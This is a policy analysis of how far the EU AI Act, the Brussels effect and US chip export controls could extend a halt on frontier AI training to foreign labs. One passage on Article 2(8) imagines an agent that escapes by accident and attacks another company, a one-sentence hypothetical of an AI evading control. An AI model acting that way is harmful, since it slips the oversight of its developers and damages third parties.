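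Suppose instead that the lab never releases the power-grid model. It trains the model in California, and its researchers there use it to write code and design its successor. The lab has no customers, staff or offices in Europe. On almost any reading, the Act would not apply, and the Commission could not order the lab to do anything.

Most frontier developers, however, have European customers and employees, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that these companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum written for an academic commentary on the Act, makes the most detailed case that it often does. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models.

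His argument starts with AI systems. The Act applies to a developer that puts a system into service, which includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union". If a Californian lab gives engineers in its Dublin office an unreleased coding agent, it has arguably put that agent into service. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, so it might apply even if the agent ran in California and only its results reached Dublin.

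General-purpose models are harder to bring under the Act, because Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, which says that a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. To do research, a model needs tools, computing power and access to the company's code, so developers usually have to build it into a larger system first. On this view, the Act covers the model inside the Dublin agent.

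The best objection also comes from Recital 97, which exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes a similar distinction. Those who agree with Pistillo could reply that an AI lab's research is essential to its products, because the internal model helps to build the next model the lab will sell. That is plausible when the next model is nearly ready for European customers, but less convincing for research that may never lead to a product.

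Relying on Recital 97 is also a problem because recitals explain an EU law but cannot override its articles, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo himself rejects a reading of Recital 109 that would widen an exemption beyond what the articles allow. He would have to show that Recital 97 only clarifies what "placing on the market" means and does not add a second way for a model to come under the Act.

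Article 2(6), one of two further exclusions for research, exempts models and systems that a developer builds and deploys solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly. A model that also helps the legal department is not solely for research, and Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research.

Pistillo distinguishes scientific research from product development by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which limits its exemption for scientific research to controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By this analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific research, while using an AI system to make better use of the company's chips would be product development. Size is a weak test, as Pistillo partly concedes, because the particle physics laboratory CERN does scientific research on an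 enormous scale. EU data protection law also uses a broad meaning of scientific research that includes privately funded technological development. A lab could argue that inventing a new way to train models is science, even if it uses the method in a product a year later.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo argues that this exclusion ends once employees start using the model for their work, because internal use counts as putting it into service. Even if he is right, much or all of the training happens before then. He leaves open whether the exclusion covers every stage of training. If it does, the Commission could not use the Act to stop a lab from training a model it had not yet used or sold.

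The Commission seems to take a fairly broad view of its powers, since its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic cover incidents that happened during tests. But both companies already sell models in Europe, and the questions do not settle whether the Act applies to every model involved. Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines those as planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes by accident and attacks another company does not fit that definition well.

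If a court accepted Pistillo's argument in full, the Commission could probably make the Californian lab block its Dublin engineers from using the model. Their colleagues in San Francisco could still use it, and the lab could keep the results out of Europe. The company would lose some of its Irish staff's work, but its research could continue.

### Copyright and training abroad

Recital 106, on copyright, is the only passage in the Act that expressly deals with training outside the EU. EU law lets publishers prevent companies from copying their work for data mining by reserving their rights. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Under the recital, any developer selling a model in the EU should comply, wherever it did the copying. The stated aim is to prevent developers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules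 elsewhere.

Suppose a Madrid newspaper reserves its rights and a lab copies its archive in California to train a model. A US court might call the copying fair use. Under the recital, the lab would still be expected to leave the archive out of the training data if it wanted to sell the model in Spain.

The main objection to Recital 106 is that copyright is territorial, so American law governs copying in California. The photo agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, but during the 2025 trial it dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Critics of the recital can add that Article 53 requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law. If that law does not apply to copying in California, a lab can comply with it there without doing anything, and a recital cannot create a duty that the article lacks.

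The recital's defenders can answer that the EU is setting a condition for selling in Europe, not declaring that anyone in California infringed copyright. EU cosmetics law already sets a similar condition. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals could apply to tests done outside the Union if a company used the results to show that its product was safe for sale in Europe. The ruling supports the EU's power to write such a rule, but the cosmetics ban was in a binding article, while the copyright wording is only in a recital. The copyright rule would be easier to defend legally if legislators moved that wording into Article 53.

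The EU could also use access to its market to discourage dangerous training. An amended Act could bar a company from selling any model in Europe if it had trained one past a set level of capability without adequate safeguards, even if it never released that model. A lab with large European sales would then have a reason to stop such a training run. The Commission would still need a way to detect secret training, and a lab with no European sales could ignore the rule.

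## Whether one jurisdiction's AI rules become global defaults

A law can change what companies do in places where it does not apply. A carmaker may build all its cars to the strictest emission standard it faces because a second version would cost more, and other governments may copy that standard into their own law. When the strict rules come from the EU, both patterns are known as the Brussels effect, after Anu Bradford's article *The Brussels Effect* (2012). If a halt on AI training spread the same way, a government could stop foreign labs without any legal authority over them.

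### Bradford's five conditions

In the 2021 interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford gives five conditions that must all hold before one jurisdiction can set rules for companies worldwide. They include a consumer market so large that few global companies can afford to abandon it, and regulatory capacity, meaning institutions able to write detailed rules and enforce them. The jurisdiction must also be willing to set stricter standards than others do, and its rules must have an inelastic target, one that cannot move away to escape them, such as consumers rather than capital.

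The last condition is non-divisibility, which means that a company must find it easier or cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to follow several. The reason may be legal, since two companies cannot merge in America and remain separate in Europe. It may also be technical, when a company cannot separate its service by market, or economic, when one large production line costs less than two small ones. Bradford says this condition matters most in her theory because it explains why companies apply some EU rules worldwide and confine others to Europe.

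Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a company decides whether to stay in the EU before it decides what to sell elsewhere. Staying is the obvious choice under most product rules, but it might not be under a halt.

### What companies did after the GDPR

The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Google and Facebook extended their new privacy policies to users everywhere that spring, which seemed to confirm Bradford's theory. Researchers have since checked whether other companies did the same.

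Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They counted the outside domains that each site contacted, for example to load an advertisement or record a visit, and estimated how far the number dropped as soon as the law took effect:

| Website's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
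|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row shows the Brussels effect, which is about three tenths the size of the change at European sites with European audiences. It was also brief. By October these non-EU sites' use of cookies had returned to its old level, and by mid-November they were contacting far more outside domains than before the law. Peukert and colleagues had no clean control group, so something else may have caused part of the drop. Some owners may also have cut back because they were unsure whether the law applied to them, rather than to save the cost of a second version.

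*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) likewise finds little spillover. Its main estimate is that the law reduced the number of trackers per publisher by about 3.9. The estimate was only 2.9 in a narrower comparison between EU users on EU sites and US users on non-EU sites. That comparison leaves out the groups most likely to blur the difference, so it should have shown a larger effect than the main one if the law had also protected many Americans.

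The evidence from privacy policies is more mixed. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, compared companies' US and EU website policies and found that 75% of the companies used the same policy for both. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, collected the policies of 693 websites every week for two years and found that only a small minority of US services had adopted GDPR-compliant practices worldwide. Most of the US services that rewrote their policies to comply deliberately limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans. The two findings may be compatible, because a company can use one policy everywhere and include a section that applies only in the EU.

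Websites still track users in Europe less than users elsewhere. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries. The sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers, on average, when the visitor was in the EU, although 28% of them showed cookie banners in all ten countries. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield" for Europeans. A company can show everyone the same banner at almost no cost, but it loses advertising revenue if it stops tracking Americans.

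### How governments copied the GDPR

Governments copied Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, more readily than companies extended it abroad. By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. The paper finds that an average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first such law since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. The total is an upper limit on the number of copies, since it includes laws far older than the GDPR. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sees a strong GDPR influence in the laws of Brazil, Thailand, China, Saudi Arabia and India. Albania's law of December 2024 explicitly aligns the country with the GDPR, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

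These governments also had something to gain, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protections it judges adequate. A country that passes a similar law can help its companies do business with Europe. Schwartz (2019) argues that the EU therefore spread its privacy law through bilateral negotiation, accepting varied ways of meeting its standard, rather than through unilateral power. The AI Act offers foreign governments no comparable reward.

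A copied law may also do little in practice. Yu and colleagues classify Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa as requiring consent before tracking, as the EU does, but rate enforcement in all four as low. By March 2026, EU authorities had issued 833 fines, totaling about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. A country that copied a halt on AI training would still need inspectors and a willingness to punish its own companies.

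### Who signed the EU's code for AI models

Before the EU adopted its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act might influence how developers everywhere built foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The clearest sign of that influence so far is the voluntary code of practice for such models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, IBM, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, as well as the large developers already mentioned. Kroet (2025) reported that the initial list had 26 names.

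xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, Euronews (2025) reported. None of the best-known Chinese developers is on the Commission's list, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

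Signing the EU code of practice does not prove that a company has changed its behaviour outside Europe. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines from the Commission, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, so they might have tested their models in much the same way without it.

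Still, the code's safety chapter fits Bradford's theory well. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon gives the same result wherever the model is sold, so a developer would save nothing by doing the test only for Europe. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies that had signed the EU code as complying with the state's own AI rules, which would let them use the same work to satisfy both regulators.

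### Products that companies kept out of Europe

Companies have been much more willing to separate their markets when a rule affects what a product does. Several large AI products reached Europe late:

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 |
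| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excludes people and companies based in the EU |

The AI Act was not the main reason for most of these delays. Google and Meta had been dealing with Ireland's privacy regulator, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. But the table shows that developers can vary their releases by country. Meta did this even for weights that anyone could download, though it had to rely on a licence that many users could ignore.

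A company can also leave a market permanently. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition tool from photographs it collected online without permission. European privacy authorities fined it tens of millions of euros and ordered it to stop processing their residents' data. Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the EU, and it continued to sell its tool to American police forces. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted this pattern for the AI Act's prohibitions. They thought companies were generally unlikely to apply the prohibitions in other countries, because a banned product has no compliant version to sell there.

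### Which governments copied AI laws

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other governments to adopt parts of the EU's approach, and some have. South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, took effect in January 2026. Like the EU Act, it places extra duties on AI used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring, requires labels on AI-generated content, and makes large foreign providers appoint a local representative. Unlike the EU Act, it bans no uses of AI, and its maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. Its safety duties for the largest models begin at 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's and ten times the EU's.

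Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed AI laws with risk categories in late 2025, and Kazakhstan also copied several of the EU's prohibited uses. Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not passed it a year later. Japan's 2025 law instead promotes AI and has no penalties. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the US federal government to copy the EU. So far neither has adopted a comprehensive AI law, and China had several narrower rules before the EU adopted its AI Act.

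Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a government copied the EU or responded to the same problem. None of these laws requires developers to stop training a model when it reaches a dangerous level of capability, and the EU Act has no such rule for them to copy.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for most high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin in August 2028. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the rules for these systems were the most likely to have a worldwide effect, so their main forecast remains untested. Companies have little reason to redesign a product for the world while the European deadline is still moving. Meanwhile, South Korea is applying rules partly modelled on European ones that the EU has yet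 to apply. The rules for general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act closest to a halt on frontier development, kept their original dates.

Copying within the United States has been faster. California enacted its frontier AI law in September 2025, New York's governor signed a similar one in December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Frankenreiter notes that David Vogel, the political scientist usually credited with the term "California effect", used it for something like this. In Vogel's account, companies that already have to meet a strict rule lobby for the same rule elsewhere. AI developers have likewise pressed states to keep their requirements consistent.

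For New York, however, aligning with California meant dropping the provision most like a halt, the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The duties that spread were the ones companies could meet by writing and filing documents.

### Applying the conditions to a training ban

Suppose the EU closed its market to any developer that trained a model above a set level of capability anywhere in the world. That market would be large enough to deter a developer only if the developer valued European sales more than its next model.

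Take a developer with profits of €10 billion a year, €2 billion of it from Europe. A new model would add €3 billion a year outside Europe. If the developer obeys the ban, it keeps its €10 billion. If it leaves Europe and trains the model, it earns €11 billion. In general, leaving pays when:

G > S

Here S is the profit the developer would lose in the halting market, and G is the profit the new model would add everywhere else. Obeying the ban would probably cost more than the example suggests, because competitors not subject to it would release better models and take some of the developer's customers.

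Ordinary AI rules rarely present a company with this choice. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a Commission estimate that the proposed Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and another study's estimate of up to 17%. A company can pay that and still make money. Frankenreiter illustrates the usual case with a manufacturer whose neighbouring country bans plastic widgets. The manufacturer can make steel widgets for that country, make them for everyone, or stop selling there. A ban on training leaves a company no compliant alternative like the steel widgets.

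The United States would have more leverage over developers with many American customers. If the company in the example earned €5 billion in the US, no plausible new model would immediately make up for losing that revenue. But a Chinese lab with few paying customers in America would lose almost nothing by ignoring a US ban.

The EU is weaker on regulatory capacity. The Commission can see which models are on sale in Europe, but it would struggle to learn what a lab was training in Texas or Inner Mongolia. A developer might keep training in secret without losing its European customers. The AI Office's small evaluation unit was built to examine models, not to find hidden training runs.

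A training ban would easily meet the strictness condition if a government adopted one and kept it. Recent history is discouraging on both points. The EU delayed its high-risk rules, and New York removed its prohibition, before either had taken effect. A foreign lab that expected the ban to end within a year might wait in another market rather than give up its training plans.

Bradford's theory also requires a target that cannot move to avoid the rule, such as European consumers. A ban on training would not meet this condition, because a training run can take place in any country with enough chips and power. The EU would be using access to its consumers to control training elsewhere. That can work, as it did with animal testing for cosmetics, but only against companies that want to sell in the EU.

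Training looks non-divisible, since a model has only one set of weights and a developer cannot train it for America while leaving it untrained for Europe. Release is easy to divide, because the company can switch the product off in one country. A halt on release would therefore probably stay within the country that ordered it, while a halt on training would force each developer to comply everywhere or leave.

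### The case that a ban would spread

Bradford's own example of mergers is the strongest reason to think developers might obey. In October 2000 General Electric agreed to buy Honeywell for more than $40 billion. Both companies were American, and US authorities had cleared the deal, but the European Commission prohibited it in July 2001. The prohibition left no compliant version of the deal, and the companies could not merge everywhere except in Europe. Neither wanted to give up its European business, so they abandoned the merger worldwide.

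A training ban tied to market access could work in the same way. Large American developers have customers, offices and data centres in Europe, and many of their business customers also operate there. A German carmaker or a French bank might not want one AI supplier for its European staff and another for everyone else. A developer that left Europe could therefore lose sales elsewhere, which would raise S in the formula above.

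The comparison with merger control has limits. General Electric kept a very profitable business when it gave up buying Honeywell, whereas an AI developer that stops training may see its existing products become obsolete. Companies must also notify the Commission of large mergers and wait for approval, and they cannot easily hide a merger. To get similar control over training, the EU would need to require developers to seek permission before starting a large run, and it would need a way to detect those that did not ask.

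Technical limits can also make a rule reach further than the government intended. The June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners because the company could not check users' nationality. This was a pure case of non-divisibility, but it depended on the order setting a short deadline and restricting access by nationality. Developers already know how to restrict a service by country.

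Governments might copy a ban even if companies did not extend it abroad. After Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, dozens of countries prohibited human cloning, most of them without pressure from a large market. Lawmakers saw a danger and had examples of laws they could adopt. A finding that a frontier model could disable a power grid might alarm them just as much, especially if their own experts could confirm it. But human cloning had almost no commercial value, whereas a country with a leading AI lab would give up a great deal by joining a halt, and its lab could gain customers if the country waited.

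## Chip export controls as a way to extend a halt

A Chinese lab with no American customers could ignore a US ban on training, but it would still need chips, and the best ones depend on American technology. The US government already restricts which chips China can buy. If it halted frontier AI development at home, it could use the same controls against foreign labs that the ban did not cover.

### How Washington controls chips made in Taiwan

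Nvidia designs its H200 AI chip in California, but TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). A direct shipment from Taiwan to Shenzhen would not enter the United States, but Washington can still control it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad because their makers used American technology.

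The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips is in section 734.9(h) of the Export Administration Regulations. It applies to chips that exceed the performance limits on the US control list and are made with specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose major equipment is made with them. TSMC's chips meet the manufacturing condition because the company uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The chip must also be going to China or another listed country, or to a company headquartered in China, wherever that company wants delivery. The seller then needs a US licence, even if the seller and the factory are both Taiwanese.

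American officials cannot raid a factory in Taiwan, but they can fine TSMC or cut off its supply of machines, spare parts and software. In May 2020 the Commerce Department applied a version of the foreign direct product rule to the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments to the company by mid-September.

The rule works less well when a manufacturer does not know who its real customer is. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a piece of silicon that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese company. The think tank CSIS later reported that officials estimated Huawei had obtained more than two million such pieces.

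### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The Commerce Department has rewritten the controls repeatedly since October 2022:

| Date | US action | Nvidia chips still on sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits computing speed and the speed of links between chips | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Drops the test of link speed and covers about 40 more countries | H20, a much slower chip |
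| December 2024 | Restricts the fast memory that AI chips need and blacklists 140 more entities | H20 |
| January 2025 | Publishes the AI diffusion rule, with licensing worldwide | H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | None of its main AI chips |
| August 2025 | Starts licensing the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | H20, though Beijing discourages purchases |

Nvidia responded to each limit by designing a chip just below it, so Chinese labs could legally buy powerful hardware for at least a year after the first controls.

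The diffusion rule would have gone furthest. It covered the weights of the most advanced closed models as well as chips, and its foreign direct product rule applied to weights produced abroad. That could have given Washington some control over a model that a foreign lab had trained on American-designed chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally rescinded the rule, including the part on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A government that wanted to restrict a foreign lab's finished model would have to write new controls on weights.

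### The H200 sales that Beijing held back

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the terms that followed in January. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number Nvidia sent to American customers for use in the United States. The chips had to pass through the United States for independent testing and were subject to a 25% tariff there.

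US checks on chip buyers seem to have been weak. The Commerce Department approved a company called New Matrix, but *New York Times* reporters found an empty building at its address, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Corporate records tied its owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions.

Beijing proved the bigger obstacle to H200 exports. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Washington had approved up to about 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

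Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong by November (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter.

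Nvidia's sales seem too small to explain the stockpile. If that $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. An eight-chip H200 server sold for about $300,000 in China's unofficial market in late 2025, or more than $37,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips, which is much closer to the reported deliveries. The stockpile may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold or that middlemen had bought elsewhere, or Reuters' sources may have overstated its size.

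The United States has largely lost control of the chips in Hong Kong, however many there are. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). If the Chinese government wanted to move the chips to the mainland during a US halt, the US government could do little to stop it.

As of December 2026, the United States still bars sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. It can still license H200s, but Nvidia is not sending any. A BIS rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Before that, exporters needed licences for about 40 countries and for companies with Chinese parents anywhere, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

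The rule also covers data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies and tightens checks on chip designers. Factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the US government has not approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight expects this to immediately disrupt Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as authorised.

### What a ban on new chips would change

A ban on chip sales reduces the number of chips a country adds, but the ones it already has keep running. If K is the stock at the start, A is the number added each year and B is the number blocked each year, the stock after t years is:

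K + (A − B)t

Analysts often compare chips in H100 equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. An H200 has about the same peak speed, so it counts as one.

Nobody outside China has a reliable count of its chips. Suppose mainland China has three million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and adds one million a year, with 700,000 coming from Chinese factories, 200,000 from smugglers and 100,000 from licensed sellers. The factory figure is based on a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has roughly 80% of an H100's peak speed, and other Chinese companies might add 200,000 H100 equivalents. The smuggling figure follows IFP's estimate of about a fifth. The starting stock of three million is a round number and could be wrong by a factor of two.

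| Policy from January 2027 | Added each year | Stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000,000 | 5.0 million |
| No licensed sales | 900,000 | 4.8 million |
| No licensed sales or smuggling | 700,000 | 4.4 million |
| The same, with Chinese output halved | 350,000 | 3.7 million |

These figures don't account for chips wearing out or for chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. They also leave out more than three million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered, according to CNA. Each card is weak enough to comply with US rules, but the order is worth more than $35 billion.

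After two years, even a perfect ban on foreign chips would leave China with only 12% fewer chips, 4.4 million instead of 5.0 million. Current controls already block most of what Chinese companies would like to buy, so a government that halted AI development could block little more. If Beijing let in the 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong, they would offset the entire reduction.

Suppose the United States halts training at 10²⁷ operations, and a Chinese lab can use 300,000 chips, a tenth of China's starting stock. If each chip runs at 40% of an H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the lab would perform 10²⁷ operations in 96 days. It could therefore train a model with as much compute as the best American one without buying any new chips.

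The same lab would take about two years and eight months to train a model ten times larger. If the lab waited two years to start, and its share grew in line with the 4.4 million total, the run would still take 22 months. A chip ban would therefore slow the next generation of models well before it stopped the current one.

Better methods would shorten that delay. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁸ operations to reach today would take an eighth as many in two years, and the lab could reach it on its original 300,000 chips in about four months. However, methods would probably improve more slowly during a US halt.

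### How many chips smugglers bring in

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate is based mainly on press reports and other public evidence. Fist also works at IFP, so IFP's later figure of a fifth may not be an independent check.

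In July 2025 the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. Court cases give firmer but much lower figures, and they cover only smugglers who have been caught. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

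Prices show how scarce the chips are. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. Sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips. If smuggling were easy and cheap, competition should have brought these prices down. But the H200 price reflects Beijing's import limits as much as American enforcement, since Washington had approved sales.

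Some Chinese companies may have been able to get chips through foreign subsidiaries instead of smugglers. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement covers such subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an enforcement gap might have let them buy Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months. Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

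### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Chinese chip output also vary widely. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while some industry analysts expected about 800,000. Part of the difference came from silicon that TSMC had unknowingly made for Huawei. Huawei could turn that silicon into finished chips in 2025 even without the factories to make as many again.

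In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. He estimated that Huawei would produce 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output would grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's. The forecast depends on China continuing to lack the best chipmaking machines and enough fast memory.

According to James's headline, by contrast, homemade chips have cornered the Chinese market. Both claims can be true, because when two governments keep Nvidia's best chips out, domestic manufacturers can take most of the sales and still leave Chinese labs short. Reuters also reports, in CNA, that Chinese chips do not yet match some of the H200's capabilities, especially for training.

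For extending a halt, total computing power matters more than market share. If Chinese factories can replace nearly all the chips that foreign companies stop selling, the controls will lose most of their effect. In the stock example, those factories already supply 70% of new computing power.

### Whether the controls have held Chinese labs back

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that chip controls failed to achieve their purpose, because the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of tightening. They think the controls may have helped Chinese labs by forcing them to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* made a similar case in 2025, citing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Its author had written about the subject with Graylin, so the two essays are not independent.

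DeepSeek's models are weaker evidence against chip export controls than they seem. The company reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 therefore shows that the first limits were badly designed. It is less informative about the later limits, which had been in force for barely a year when DeepSeek released the model.

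A narrower gap between American and Chinese models would not prove that the export controls had failed. Chinese labs were distilling American models during the same years, and they might have caught up completely with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the ban's effect. Tencent also warned later that a chip shortage would slow its training.

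In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could import limited numbers of H200 chips for training but should favour Chinese chips for running models, according to a report by The Information that CNA cites. Beijing appears to want both the training power and a domestic chip industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that Beijing would not have turned down the H200, the better chip, if it were in an all-out race. But Beijing did not refuse it entirely, and it could be racing hard and still be unwilling to depend on a supplier that Washington might cut off again.

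Better data could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would need to know how many chips of each kind every Chinese lab had each quarter, and how much computing went into each major model. They could then compare labs that suddenly gained or lost chips with similar labs that did not. For example, if the companies that received 10,000 H200s in 2026 gain on American models while the others fall behind, that would support the case for controls. If there is no difference after allowing for distillation, Graylin and Rosenwasser's case would look much stronger. The comparison would not test their claim that controls led China to invest more in its own chips. For that, researchers would have to estimate how much China would have invested without the controls.

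### Two bills that link a US halt to exports

Existing export controls do not depend on whether the United States restrains its own labs. Two bills in Congress would make that connection.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsors the matching House bill. The Act would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed certain laws and expressly ended the moratorium. Its definition of an AI data centre covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with very high-powered server racks or liquid cooling. The bill would not stop anyone from training, using or releasing a model in an existing data centre.

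Section 4 would require the commerce secretary to ban exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without laws comparable to the ones Congress is supposed to pass. Those laws would have to provide for:

- government approval of AI products before release
- protection against job losses, and a public share in AI companies' wealth
- data centres that do not raise electricity bills or harm the climate, take no subsidies, create union jobs and have local consent

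No country, including the United States, has all of these, so the export ban would at first cover every other country, including Britain, Japan and China. American companies could not send chips to their own data centres in Norway. The bill sets no minimum performance for the hardware, so the ban would cover the RTX Pro 5500 if the buyer planned to use it for AI at scale.

The ban might still not cover some chips that TSMC ships directly from Taiwan. The bill uses existing definitions of exports and transfers but does not change the foreign direct product rule, which for advanced chips applies only to listed countries and certain companies. The Commerce Department would probably have to extend that rule to stop a Taiwanese-made chip from being shipped to France.

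The conditions are also a poor test of restraint. More than 700 models had completed China's filing process for public AI services by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. China could go further and stop all frontier training, but still not meet the conditions because its data centres had no union jobs. A country that met every condition could keep training, as long as it approved products before their release.

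The second bill, the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would halt much more at home. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that after the bill's pause on advanced development, labs would need permission from a new federal department to work on advanced AI and would have to give it full access to their data centres. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

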